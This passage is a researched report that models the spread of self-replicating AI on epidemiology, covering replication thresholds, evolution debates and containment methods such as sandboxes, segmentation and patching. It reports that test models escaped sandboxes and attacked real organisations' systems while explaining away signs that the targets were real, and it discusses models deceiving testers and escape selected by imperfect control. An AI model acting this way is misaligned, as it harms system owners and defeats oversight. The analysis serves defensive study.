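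James Lloyd-Smith and co-authors used this approach in *Nature* in 2005 to study superspreading, and estimated *k* at 0.16 for the SARS outbreak in Singapore. *Share-Borne AI Virus* reports a range of roughly 0.1 to 0.6 for SARS and COVID-19, and a measured value of 0.79 for its own spreading prompt across four AI models. The models varied widely, from a *k* of 0.37 for Kimi-K2.6 to no detectable unevenness for GPT-5.6 Luna. The table shows solutions to the equation with *R* at 1.5.

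| Dispersion (*k*) | Example | Chance that one introduction dies out | Chance that at least one of ten takes off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | Perfectly even spread | 42% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.79 | The spreading prompt | 70% | 97% |
| 0.16 | SARS in Singapore | 90% | 66% |
| 0.1 | Low end of the range for SARS and COVID-19 | 93% | 50% |

Nobody has measured *k* for an AI that copies its own weights. It would probably be small if some copies reached large, badly secured data centers while most reached single machines that could hardly run them. Uneven spread makes outbreaks rarer but more explosive. After the same large number of generations, a surviving outbreak with a *k* of 0.1 will be about nine times as large, on average, as a surviving outbreak with the same *R* but even spread.

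### Why repeated releases matter

If one introduction dies out with probability *q*, then *m* separate introductions all die out with probability *qᵐ*. Even with *k* at 0.1, where a single introduction dies out 93% of the time, the chance that at least one of 50 survives is 97%. One failed release is therefore weak evidence that an AI system cannot spread. Anyone with an open-weight model can easily try again, and someone who controls thousands of hijacked computers could start copies on all of them at once, which makes extinction by chance very unlikely.

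The formula treats the introductions as independent, and they may not be. If every release uses the same software, a single bug may make them all fail. But a person who sees why one release failed can fix the bug before the next.

Repeated releases matter even when *R* is below 1. With *R* at 0.8, 1,000 releases lead to about 5,000 copies, although no chain lasts. Cadotte proves more generally that the expected number of unauthorized copies can grow without limit if a growing population of authorized AI systems keeps producing them, even though every chain dies out.

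The size of a release may also matter, because AI copies might help each other in ways that viruses in different people do not. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) models a population that shares its discoveries, so its chance of breaking into new computers rises with the number of copies. Ecologists call this pattern a strong Allee effect, in which a population shrinks below a critical size and grows above it. One release of 1,000 cooperating copies could then succeed even if 1,000 isolated releases of one copy each would fail.

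In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a group of 16 agents succeeds in 10% of attempts but would need to succeed in 20% for new copies to balance losses. Each doubling of the group reduces its failure rate by about 2.4%, so 32 agents succeed in about 12% of attempts. The critical size, at which the group reaches 20%, is about 463 agents. A laboratory that tested only 16 would see the population shrink and might wrongly conclude that the system was safe.

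The critical size depends heavily on the benefit of cooperation, which is hard to measure. Doubling the exponent that represents this benefit would give a critical size of about 86, and halving it would give about 13,400. The model also assumes that a successful joint attempt makes room for new copies in proportion to the size of the group, so a group ten times as large would have to gain ten times as many computers from one success. This would be true of a weakness that gives access to a whole cloud provider, but not of one that gives access to a single server. Crawley and Tanaka present their model as a framework for experiments, not a forecast. They note that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but its published results on cybersecurity tasks cover groups of at most 16 agents.

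### What nobody has measured outside a laboratory

*R* for a self-replicating AI is the number of suitable computers a copy finds each day, multiplied by the fraction on which it succeeds in installing itself and by the number of days it lasts. Good laboratory measurements exist only for the success rate, and they come from computers with deliberate weaknesses. Nobody has measured how often copies would succeed against ordinary security, how fast they would find targets on the open internet, or how long they would last before someone removed them. Also unknown are the number of susceptible computers, the links between them, and how much the number of new copies varies from one copy to the next.

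These gaps leave *R* almost unconstrained. Suppose a copy finds 0.1 to 10 suitable computers a day, succeeds on 1% to 33% of them, and lasts 1 to 30 days. None of these guesses is absurd, but together they allow any *R* from 0.001 to 99. Nobody can therefore use the model to predict whether a released AI would cause an epidemic, how many computers it would reach, or what share of the internet would need protection.

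Defenders can still use the model to compare measures. Because *R* is a product, removing copies twice as fast reduces it as much as halving their success rate, so a defender can choose whichever is cheaper. The model also helps evaluators interpret a test. If an AI system succeeds in 6% of attempts and defenders usually remove copies within a day, a copy would need to find about 17 suitable targets in that day to replace itself. If that is very unlikely, the system is probably below the threshold for now.

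Researchers could narrow some of the ranges without releasing anything. They could survey how many servers with powerful GPUs are exposed to the internet and test success rates on the ordinary, defended networks of companies that agree to take part. Records of cryptojacking, in which criminals secretly use other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency, could provide a first estimate of how long a program that uses a lot of computing power can run before the computer's owner notices.

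## Could self-replicating AI emerge and evolve as new pathogens do?

A virus that passes from an animal to people usually spreads poorly among them at first, because it has adapted to a different host. Most such viruses never spread widely, but a few, such as HIV, have adapted to people and caused pandemics. Self-replicating AI might also spread poorly at first and improve as it copies itself. Biologists and philosophers disagree about how likely this is, partly because they disagree about whether AI development resembles evolution in the wild or the breeding of farm animals.

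### Five stages from animal disease to human disease

*Origins of major human infectious diseases* (Wolfe, Dunavan and Diamond, 2007) describes five stages through which an animal pathogen can become a human one. A pathogen moves from stage 1 to stage 2 by spillover, which means passing from its usual host species into a new one. The last column of the table gives a possible equivalent for AI, in which computers whose owners have agreed to run the system take the place of animals.

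| Stage | Pathogen | Example | Possible equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infects only animals | Most malaria parasites | A system copies itself only onto computers whose owners allow it |
| 2 | Passes from animals to people, but not between people | Rabies | A copy runs on a computer without the owner's permission but makes no further copies |
| 3 | Passes between people a few times and dies out | Ebola | Unauthorized copies make more copies, but every chain ends |
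| 4 | Circulates in animals and can also spread among people for a long time | Influenza A | Unauthorized copies sustain themselves, while authorized systems continue to start new chains |
| 5 | Infects only people | Measles | Unauthorized copies persist even after everyone stops running the authorized system |

*R* among people is below 1 at stage 3 and can exceed 1 at stage 4, according to *Towards integrated surveillance-response systems for the prevention of future pandemics*.

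Pathogens do not inevitably move up the scale. Of the 25 major diseases that Wolfe and colleagues studied, nearly half had not reached stage 5. Rabies, for example, spreads through bites, so people rarely pass it to each other. *Why emerging infectious diseases are becoming more complex in the twenty-first century* (Li and Tay, 2026) gives the example of MERS, a coronavirus that people repeatedly catch from camels. The protein that the virus uses to enter cells is present in the upper airways of camels but not of humans, which helps explain why people seldom pass it on outside hospitals.

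An AI system could stop spreading for similar reasons. If the small model that GLM-5.2 installed in Anthropic's spreading test could not repeat the process, every device it was installed on would be a dead end, as people usually are for rabies.

How far a pathogen spreads also depends on the setting. Wolfe and colleagues put Ebola at stage 3 because its outbreaks had always died out quickly. But from 2014 to 2016, after reaching crowded cities, it infected more than 28,000 people in West Africa. Similarly, an AI system that dies out on one network might spread on another.

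Wolfe and colleagues also explain which animals are likely to be sources of human disease. Chimpanzees are rare and seldom meet people, but they have passed on many infections because they are closely related to humans. Rodents are more distant relatives, but they can also be sources because they are abundant and live in people's houses. For AI, data-center servers are comparable to chimpanzees because they resemble the computers on which AI systems already run. Household devices are more like rodents, since they are poor hosts but far more numerous.

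As far as anyone has reported, self-replicating AI is still at stage 1. The laboratory experiments show some of the abilities a system would need at stage 3 or 4, much as the ferret experiments did for bird flu. But an AI system need not go through the stages in order, because someone who built a system with *R* above 1 could release it straight into stage 4.

### How a pathogen that is dying out can start an epidemic

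A pathogen with *R* below 1 dies out unless something raises *R*. Antia, Regoes and colleagues showed in *The role of evolution in the emergence of infectious diseases* (2003) that mutation can raise *R* before the chain of infections ends. Each new infection gives the pathogen another chance to mutate, so a pathogen with *R* just below 1 gets many more chances than one that hardly spreads.

In their model, each infected person infects *R* others on average, and only luck makes the number differ from person to person. Each new infection has a small probability, µ, of being a mutant with *R* above 1. One introduction from an animal leads to an average of *R*/(1 − *R*) further infections, so the chance that it causes an epidemic is roughly

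µ × *R*/(1 − *R*) × *s*,

where *s* is the chance that the mutant's own chain does not die out by bad luck. Suppose µ is one in 1,000 and the mutant has an *R* of 1.5, which makes *s* about 58%.

| *R* before mutation | Average further infections per introduction | Chance that one introduction causes an epidemic | Chance that at least one of 1,000 does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.006% | 6% |
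| 0.5 | 1 | 0.06% | 44% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.5% | 99% |

All of these chains would die out without mutation, but when mutation can occur, raising *R* from 0.5 to 0.9 makes an epidemic about nine times as likely. If the pathogen needs two mutations, and the first leaves *R* unchanged, an epidemic is much less likely, but *R* matters even more. Each introduction then has about a one in 21,000 chance of causing an epidemic at an *R* of 0.9, and one in 1.7 million at 0.5. Lowering *R* is therefore worthwhile even when it is already below 1.

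Fast mutation can make up for a very low *R*. *Epidemic spreading under mutually independent intra- and inter-host pathogen evolution* describes a simulated pathogen that started with an *R* of 0.25 and almost disappeared before it mutated and spread widely. Its mutation rate was 100 times as high as in the paper's simulation of an ordinary pandemic.

For AI, a mutation is any change that a copy passes on to its own copies. If a system passes on only its weights and a fixed set of instructions, µ is practically zero, because computers copy files exactly. But a system could also pass on notes, revised instructions or new software. In Anthropic's setup test, notes from earlier agents raised the success rate from 45% to between 61% and 84%. If *R* rose in the same proportion, an *R* of 0.7 would increase to between 0.95 and 1.3. The test covered only one step of replication, so this calculation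 only illustrates what inherited notes might do in an outbreak.

An AI system might also produce, far more often than a virus does, changes that help it spread. If a system started with an *R* of 0.5 and one in 1,000 new copies had a change that raised *R* to 1.5, each release would have a 0.06% chance of causing an epidemic. If one in ten new copies had such a change, the chance would be about 5%.

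So far, however, AI systems have become better at replication mainly because developers have released better models. The Claude models' rapid improvement in Palisade Research's tests did not come from mutation in a chain of copies. Antia and colleagues note that *R* can also rise through changes in the animal population a pathogen comes from, or in the density or behavior of its new hosts. For AI, the equivalents are better models and more household devices that can run them. A system's failure to spread one year is therefore only weak evidence that its successor will fail too.

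### Breeders and ecosystems

*Evolvable AI*, an April 2026 paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. Such evolution requires copying, inherited traits, variation in those traits, and selection (some variants leave more copies than others), but it does not require genes or cells.

Müller and colleagues distinguish two ways AI could evolve. In a breeder scenario, humans decide which systems count as successful and control their reproduction, as farmers do with wheat. In an ecosystem scenario, nobody chooses, and whatever copies itself best becomes more common. That could include variants that steal computing power or deceive people. The researchers consider the breeder scenario less likely to end in catastrophe, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push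 technology into a new phase of evolution*.

Developers already use selection to improve AI. Some generate many versions of a model's instructions and keep the best. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system from 2025, applies selection to coding agents. It picks an agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version, and tests the result on programming problems. Agents that do well are more likely to be picked as the starting point for later ones.

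Exact copying would not prevent selection if a population already contained several variants. Cadotte proves that selection can push a population past a safety limit even if no agent's behavior changes. Suppose that 99% of agents make an unauthorized copy 1% of the time, while the other 1% do so 10% of the time and multiply twice as fast. After ten generations, the riskier variant makes up 91% of the population, and the average rate has risen from about 1% to 9%. An evaluator who tested only the initially common variant would not have foreseen this rise.

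### What evolved in digital worlds

Müller and colleagues draw on experiments with simple programs that copy themselves. The best known is Tierra, which the biologist Thomas Ray built more than 30 years ago. Its programs competed for memory and processor time, and Ray set them no goal. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* (Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues, 2013) reports that selection favored fast copying, so the programs became shorter. Some lost part of their copying code and ran their neighbors' code instead. Ray called these programs parasites. According to The Brighter Side of News, the host programs evolved resistance, and new parasites then evolved to exploit the old ones.

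In *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism* (2021), Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg report a similar result. They wrote a replicator by hand and allowed small copying errors. Parasites appeared almost at once, and the whole population died out in 12 of 20 runs. The researchers examined one of the surviving runs in detail and found that the replicators had evolved defenses, including a slower copying process that reduced the parasites' advantage and a check that stopped most parasites from using the copying code.

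These experiments are good evidence that cheating can evolve without intelligence or intent. They are weaker evidence about AI on the internet, because the researchers designed their programs to survive mutation. Fortuna and colleagues explain that the computer viruses of the 1980s replicated but did not evolve, and that in a forerunner of Tierra, mutations made many programs unstable. Hickinbotham and colleagues used a programming language in which no sequence of instructions can crash. The parasites also exploited other programs, not people, and often destroyed the population they depended on. However, an AI that passes on notes in plain English might tolerate changes better than ordinary software, since a language model can usually make sense of a badly written note.

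### Why evolution might not wait for human-level intelligence

Müller and colleagues think the ability to evolve toward greater complexity may be a more important milestone than artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at all mental tasks), which is the focus of many discussions of AI risk. They point out that the rabies virus has no intelligence but changes the behavior of mammals in ways that help it spread. Cyanobacteria, the microbes that first filled the air with oxygen, made much of the planet hostile to earlier life without intending to. AI systems and people use some of the same resources, so an efficient replicator could harm people just by taking resources that people need.

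Rabies shows that an organism can manipulate a much cleverer one, but that this is not enough for an epidemic, since rabies remains at stage 2 in humans. It also became good at manipulating mammals through a long history of selection, which no AI system has had.

Müller and colleagues expect AI to need less time, because its variation need not be random. A system could pass on what it learned, which biologists call Lamarckian inheritance. It could also work out which abilities would help it survive, then search online for code that provides them. Bacteria do something similar when they acquire resistance genes from other species rather than through mutation.

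*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares these kinds of evolution mathematically. Under ordinary selection, the best variant has to outgrow the others, which takes a long time if it starts out rare. A variant that begins at one in a million and doubles relative to its rivals each generation needs about 20 generations to make up half the population. With Lamarckian inheritance, every individual can learn the better behavior and pass it on, so its initial rarity no longer matters. Adaptation is faster still when agents generate several variants of themselves and keep the best.

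This ranking holds only if the agents learn effectively, and faster adaptation can take a population in the wrong direction. When Lo and Zhao gave agents a faulty measure of success, generating more variants made them approach the wrong behavior sooner. Similarly, AI copies that measured success by how many computers they entered might become so conspicuous that defenders removed them all. Selection could eventually correct such a mistake, but perhaps slowly.

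### Is AI domesticated?

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich had already argued in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024) that AI evolution is more like domestication. They accept that AI development meets the minimal definition of natural selection, but they think evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents direct more of it. Companies choose which models to keep and want obedient ones, so there is no reason to expect selfish ones. Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems could be very dangerous if they went feral, meaning they reproduced without human supervision.

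Müller and colleagues answered this argument in their April paper. Boudry responded in an essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, which quotes their objections at length, and then in a short PNAS commentary. Müller and colleagues replied to the commentary in July.

They first disagree about whether current research is approaching an ecosystem scenario. Müller and colleagues cite the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step in that direction. Boudry objects that its designers chose the programming tests that largely determine which agents reproduce, and that no agent reproduces outside the experiment. Boudry is right on the facts. The system shows that software can produce useful variation in itself, but not that selection has escaped human control.

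Müller and colleagues also argue that nobody is in charge of open-weight models. Users, hobbyists and competitors all copy and modify them, and some select for addictive or malicious behavior. Müller and colleagues say this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry replies that medieval crops and dog breeds also came from thousands of separate breeders. He argues that different breeders want different things, which makes it less likely that all AI systems will become selfish in the same way. If criminals select for malicious behavior, he says, the harm comes from human intentions rather than from blind evolution.

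Much of this disagreement is about definitions. Both sides accept that some people will select for harmful traits, and whether the resulting software counts as domesticated matters little to the victim of an attack. The underlying factual question is whether each act of copying still needs a human decision. A hobbyist decides to download a model, but a worm that chooses its own targets needs no further human decisions to copy itself once someone has released it. By Boudry's own criteria, that worm is feral, even if a person built it.

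Müller and colleagues disagree with Boudry about whether breeding for intelligence weakens human control. Farmers have selected animals for traits such as milk yield, which do not help the animals escape, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability. Müller and colleagues say this closes "the very gap that enables human control". Boudry replies that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control, and argues that a desire for dominance has to come from programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

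Chess programs are a weak comparison because they can only choose chess moves, whereas an AI agent that can break into computers has the means to escape. But Boudry is right that being able to escape doesn't imply wanting to, and the models that Palisade Research tested broke in because researchers told them to. Evaluators could investigate this by measuring whether stronger models make more unauthorized copies of themselves when nobody has asked them to.

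Müller and colleagues reply that breeding can still go wrong, because tests can miss rare failures and making a system more useful can make it harder to control. Lo and Zhao's result supports part of this, since a developer who uses a faulty test to select models will get the wrong behavior sooner if they try more variants.

The two sides also interpret deception differently. Müller and colleagues say that models already deceive and can hide dangerous behavior from testers. Boudry thinks they are imitating human writing, much as a model might declare its love in a romance. Boudry adds in *What Does AI Want?* that such a model has no interests of its own, because its survival doesn't depend on a cycle of reproduction and selection. Developers also retrain models that deceive, so deception currently reduces a model's chances of survival.

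In their July reply, Müller and colleagues say that deception gives an AI system leverage over people whether the deception evolved or came from training, and that the system could use this leverage to gain the ability to replicate. Boudry may be right about where deception comes from, but that doesn't show that the deception is harmless. Boudry's account is also less reassuring about self-replicating AI, because copies that compete to survive would be in the kind of cycle that Boudry says current models lack. Developers can also retrain a model to remove only the deception they notice.

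### The "Wuhan moment" and how near the danger is

Müller and colleagues warned in April that AI was close to a "Wuhan moment with worldwide repercussions". Boudry calls this overblown. The virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had long been under selection for transmission in bats and other animals, whereas humans have controlled AI throughout its history. Boudry adds that this difference would remain even if the virus had escaped from a laboratory, because it would still have been only a few mutations away from a successful wild virus.

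Müller and colleagues reply that Boudry misread the comparison. They agree that the virus evolved in an ecosystem scenario and that AI "may just be at the first steps". They meant that stricter rules could have constrained routes of infection scientists already knew about. On this reading, the comparison is a reason to prepare early, but it no longer indicates how soon an AI outbreak might happen.

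Boudry's argument has a gap too. A wild virus gets its ability to spread from natural selection, but engineers can build that ability into software. AI systems lack a wild virus's long record of success against real defenses. This is a good reason to doubt that they would spread well today, but it does not show that they would need millions of years to become able to.

The self-replication tests that Müller and colleagues cite as evidence of a near-term threat show that AI can copy itself, but not that the copies inherit useful differences. Cadotte says that proving autonomous Darwinian evolution would require showing that inherited differences affect which lineages leave descendants. By a looser standard, AI is already evolving, because people copy models, the models vary, and people reuse some more than others. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) takes this view, but finds no proof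 yet of what Szathmáry calls a major transition, a reorganization of life on the scale of the origin of multicellular organisms.

Rana and Singh make the dispute more concrete by listing five properties that regulators should look for in an AI system and the software around it. Researchers have shown all five, but in different systems.

| Property | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Replication without human help | Qwen3.6-27B produced a chain of three copies on rented machines |
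| Changes that persist and pass to later copies | Agents in Anthropic's setup test used notes from earlier generations |
| A way to produce variation | The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its agents' code |
| Selection | Better coding agents have more descendants in the Darwin Gödel Machine, on tests that humans chose |
| Access to outside systems | The Toronto worm found and entered computers on a sealed network |

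Researchers could combine them in one experiment by letting copies spread through a sealed network for many generations, then testing whether late copies spread better than the original against the same targets. A second group of copies that could not pass on notes would show whether inheritance made the difference. But if the experiment succeeded, it would produce a better replicator, making it the AI equivalent of gain-of-function research. Researchers could reduce the danger by having the copies compete at a harmless task, though the result would then be weaker evidence about break-ins.

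The two sides are much closer on policy than on timing. Boudry supports the measures that Müller and colleagues propose to keep AI reproduction under human control, and thinks governments should probably ban agents able to reproduce in the wild. Boudry expects some to get loose eventually, by accident or through malice, and agrees that they would be hard to eradicate because attempts to remove them would favor the ones that escape. But Boudry expects a long arms race, not the end of humanity, since parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. This is somewhat reassuring about extinction, but much less so about lesser disasters. Smallpox, for example, killed hundreds of millions of people in the 20th century without ever threatening to wipe out humanity.

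### Can a replicator do harm without evolving?

A replicator can do serious harm without evolving, as the WannaCry worm did when it disrupted hospitals. A designed AI replicator would need only an *R* above 1 and a harmful goal, or enough copies to overload the computers they ran on. A virus usually needs inherited changes to infect a new kind of host, but a language model can adapt to an unfamiliar computer without changing its weights.

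Evolution would matter more for how long an outbreak lasted. If every copy had the same weights and instructions, a reliable way to detect or disable one would probably work against the rest, but if copies varied, some might survive and multiply. Evolution could also make a replicator stop serving its maker's purposes. Suppose a criminal released an AI worm to steal passwords. A copy that lost the instruction to steal could spend more time spreading, much as the parasites in Tierra benefited from dropping code they didn't need. After enough generations, most copies might steal nothing, and the criminal would have no more control over them than anyone else.

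People could also make the improvements themselves. A criminal could watch which copies lasted longest, modify them and release them again. This would be a breeder scenario with a hostile breeder, and it would require no scientific advance in open-ended evolution. Boudry argues that humans still choose what to copy, but that would offer no protection if the person choosing were a criminal.

Checking for Rana and Singh's five properties would also miss some dangerous replicators. A worm that copies itself exactly lacks two of the five, because it passes on no changes and produces no inherited variation, but it could still have an *R* above 1. Rana and Singh intend their assessment to supplement existing checks on AI systems, and those checks would need to cover how well a system can spread without changing.

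## Which containment methods carry over from pathogens to AI?

Methods for keeping pathogens away from new hosts range from sealed laboratories to vaccines. Most have a digital counterpart, and a few work better on computers than on people. Others work less well because a capable AI system, unlike a virus, can study the barriers meant to contain it.

### Sealed laboratories and sealed networks

A high-containment laboratory controls everything that leaves it, including air, waste and staff. The counterpart for software is a sandbox, a test environment with no way to reach other computers. A sandbox is simpler to seal because a program can't escape through the air or on someone's glove. But the isolation usually depends on software too, and software has flaws that a capable model might find.

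Guan and colleagues, the Toronto-led team, tested their worm on virtual machines, which are simulated computers that run on a real one. They put four barriers outside the virtual machines, where the worm could not alter them:

- A filter blocked all traffic leaving the virtual machines unless a rule allowed it.
- A substitute download service looked like the internet but supplied only files that the team had saved in advance.
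- The laboratory's servers blocked the remaining routes out.
- A cryptographic check stopped anyone from accidentally starting the worm outside the test network.

Other software continuously monitored these barriers and repaired any that changed. Only team members have the worm's code and experimental data. The team plans to vet outside researchers, and any who pass will have to accept conditions on use. The team informed several Canadian government bodies before publishing, and plans to release the test network but not the worm.

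Guan and colleagues had to devise new institutional procedures for this kind of research. They recommend that independent reviewers assess each experiment's containment plan separately from its science, with minimum standards for isolation, monitoring and a way to shut everything down. They expect more capable models to need more layers of containment than their own experiments used.

### What Anthropic borrowed from biosafety levels

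Anthropic (2023) modeled its AI Safety Levels "loosely" on biosafety levels, the four-step scale for laboratories. Level 1 was for systems that obviously couldn't cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program, and level 2 was for the chatbots of the time. A model would reach level 3 if it could greatly help someone cause a catastrophe, or if it succeeded on half of a set of tasks related to surviving and replicating without human help. Higher levels required stronger security and stricter conditions of use. Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models.

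Anthropic acknowledged in the policy that biosafety levels classify microbes that already exist, whereas the higher AI levels were for systems nobody had built. It left level 4 and above undefined and likened the process to "building the airplane while flying it". *Vaniver's thoughts on Anthropic's RSP* calls such levels necessarily speculative. A commenter on that post who had worked in biosafety level 3 laboratories liked the comparison with biosafety levels but objected that Anthropic's commitments were voluntary. A laboratory that breaks the NIH's rules can lose its grants, whereas Anthropic wrote its own levels, judged its own models and could change the rules.

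Anthropic has since changed its safety levels a lot. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the ability to replicate stopped triggering level 3 automatically in October 2024 and became a "checkpoint" that leads to further tests. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) reported that preset levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", because tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed one. The company rewrote the policy, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that it dropped its pledge to pause. It now uses the levels only to describe safeguards already in place. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that adopted similar frameworks after 2023, and considers it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow.

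Biologists face the same ambiguity when an experiment is meant to produce a new kind of microbe, so it doesn't by itself make the comparison a bad one. A more practical problem was that the 2023 policy listed escape during internal use as a risk, but most of the containment measures in its levels were meant to stop people from stealing the weights. A model with a network connection can do damage elsewhere even if its weights never move.

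### Accidental escapes from AI tests

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models entered real organizations' systems during security exercises. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, and then searched about 481 million records without finding anything else as serious.

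Anthropic's models reached outside systems during testing without needing to break out of their test environment. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner Irregular had left the environment connected to the internet, although the prompts stated that the models had no internet access. No model copied itself. In the most damaging case, Claude Opus 4.7 gained access to a database with several hundred rows of a real organization's data. In another, code from Claude Mythos 5 ran on 15 outside computers within about an hour, before a website's automatic security system removed it.

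Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", which was the setup of the test environment. The table lists the safeguards that failed or were missing.

| Safeguard | What went wrong | What Anthropic does or asks of its partners now |
|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | Internet access was on, and neither company had checked carefully enough | Verify isolation before every evaluation, and have the model try to break out under supervision |
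| Instructions | Prompts said there was no internet access but set no limits on where to look | State targets and limits as orders |
| Live monitoring | Nobody was watching these runs as they happened | An automatic monitor alerts a person and ends any run that exceeds its limits |
| Later review | Anthropic generally checked only a sample of records | Automated review covers more of them |
| Misuse filters | Anthropic had turned them off to measure the models' full ability | Filters stay reduced in such tests, so the other layers have to hold |
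| The model's own judgment | Models explained away signs that a target was real or off limits | New tests and training address this behavior |

The closest parallel in biology is the set of CDC accidents in which workers dropped several precautions at once because they mistakenly believed material was safe. Anthropic likewise turned off its filters and told the models they were in a simulation because it believed the environment was sealed. The OpenAI case is more like a microbe passing through a filter that engineers thought was sound. Checking the settings would have prevented Anthropic's incidents, but only a stronger sandbox would have stopped OpenAI's models.

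When SARS left a Beijing laboratory in 2004, it was carried out by people who could infect others, and health officials had to trace their contacts. Claude's weights, by contrast, stayed on Anthropic's computers, so the company could stop the model by ending the run. A self-replicating AI with the same open connection might have left a working copy behind, and the incident in January went unnoticed for about seven months.

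An AI system can also decline to leave, which no microbe can do. One of the Claude models stopped its attack after concluding that the target was real, but when Anthropic restarted it from earlier points in the run, it usually continued the attack. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures, but in September it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had reasoned with a bias toward continuing. In a simulated version of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Because this restraint is so unreliable, it can only supplement a sealed network.

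### Quarantine and network segmentation

Quarantine lowers *R* by keeping people who may be infected away from others until they no longer pose a risk. The owner of a suspect computer can do the same by disconnecting it. An administrator can also prepare for an outbreak through network segmentation, which divides a network into parts and allows only necessary traffic between them, much as a hospital keeps infectious patients on a separate ward.

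Isolation is probably the method that transfers best. An administrator can disconnect a machine in seconds, and wiping it usually removes the infection completely. Guan and colleagues call their undivided test network a worst case. Their worm reached about 20 of its 33 hosts, but if they had split the network into three sealed groups of 11, an outbreak that began in one group could have reached at most 11. The worm also took about five days to reach half the network, which would have given people time to respond, though faster models will shorten that delay.

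The same principle applies inside AI companies. In 2024 Anthropic planned to divide its systems into compartments so that a break-in to one would do limited damage, and it has since set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default.

Digital quarantine can't rely on waiting, however. Health officials can release people once the longest known incubation period has passed, but an AI copy could sit idle for a year and then resume, so the owner has to inspect or wipe the machine. Copies can also spread between network segments wherever useful traffic must pass, and a copy with a stolen password may look like an ordinary user. Guan and colleagues therefore recommend checking identity and permission at every request, even inside a network.

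### Vaccines and patches

A vaccine prepares the immune system to fight a particular pathogen, and an outbreak can't grow once the protected share of the population reaches 1 − 1/*R*. A patch, an update that repairs a software flaw, can likewise protect a computer. Patches are easier to supply than vaccines, since a company can send one to millions of computers in a day. But owners often delay installing them. The WannaCry worm exploited a flaw for which a patch had been available for months.

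Patching one flaw against an AI system that can exploit others is like vaccinating against one strain of a pathogen that has many. Suppose a computer has three flaws, and a copy of the system has an independent 30% chance of exploiting each. Its chance of getting in is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Repairing one flaw reduces that to 51%, and repairing two reduces it to 30%. The last repair helps most because it reduces the chance from 30% to zero, so an owner who stops early gets less protection than the number of patches suggests.

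New flaws make this harder. The Toronto worm used published notices to gain full control in 41 of 67 attempts on hosts with flaws that were newer than its model's training. An announcement meant to help defenders can start a race between the worm and the people installing the patch. Guan and colleagues recommend using AI to find an organization's weaknesses before an attacker does, and automating the tests that check whether a patch works. Defenders have an advantage here because they can examine their own systems openly and at length.

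### Less uniform hosts

A mixture of operating systems leaves an ordinary computer worm with fewer hosts, just as a mixture of crop varieties limits a disease that attacks only one of them.

Mixing different types of host works less well against a worm that adapts. Guan and colleagues' worm used the same model against every type of host, though some were harder to take over. It succeeded in 72% of attempts on one type of weakness but only 34% to 49% on three others, partly because its model was less familiar with Windows commands. Better models may close that gap. Different hardware doesn't offer much protection either, since a small model in Anthropic's setup test got another model running on eight of nine hardware types.

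Variety also makes more work for administrators, who must learn and patch more kinds of software. Variety may be more useful in the defenses than in the hosts. If every company relied on the same monitoring program, an AI system that got past it in one place could use the same method everywhere.

### Organisms that need the laboratory

Biologists can alter a bacterium so that it needs a nutrient found only in the laboratory and starves if it escapes. They can also add a kill switch, a set of genes that kills the cell when a signal from the laboratory disappears. Either safeguard can fail if a mutation removes the dependence. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision pathways for genetically modified phosphate-solubilizing bacteria*, argue that designers can make escape too rare to detect by giving essential genes several separate dependencies, but caution that predicting the exact rate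 still requires strong assumptions.

A software company can make a program contact a license server before it starts, or encrypt a model's weights so that only approved chips can run them. The Toronto team's cryptographic check created this kind of dependence, since the worm was not supposed to start without confirmation that it was inside the test network. Such a check guards well against accidents but offers little protection against a thief who has the code and can delete the check.

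The same weakness makes licenses a poor safeguard for open-weight models. Chen and colleagues want to build dependence into genes that a bacterium can't live without, whereas a license check is usually separate from the weights, and the model works just as well after someone removes it. Tying encrypted weights to particular chips is a stronger safeguard, but one leaked unencrypted copy would defeat it permanently. Hossaini's proposed limits on machines that gather their own energy would keep machines dependent on electricity that people supply. They wouldn't stop a copy on a hijacked computer, because the computer's owner is already paying for the power.

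### How imperfect control selects for escape

An antibiotic that kills most of the bacteria in a patient leaves the resistant ones with less competition, and their descendants inherit the resistance. Biologists call a variant that survives a control measure an escape variant. In a passage Boudry quotes, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry predict that any attempt to control evolving AI, "unless 100% efficient", will likewise favor systems that can get around it.

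Suppose 10,000 copies each try once to pass a barrier that fails once in 1,000 tries. The expected number of escapes is

10,000 × 1/1,000 = 10.

If the copies must also pass a second barrier, equally strong and independent of the first, the expected number is

10,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 0.01.

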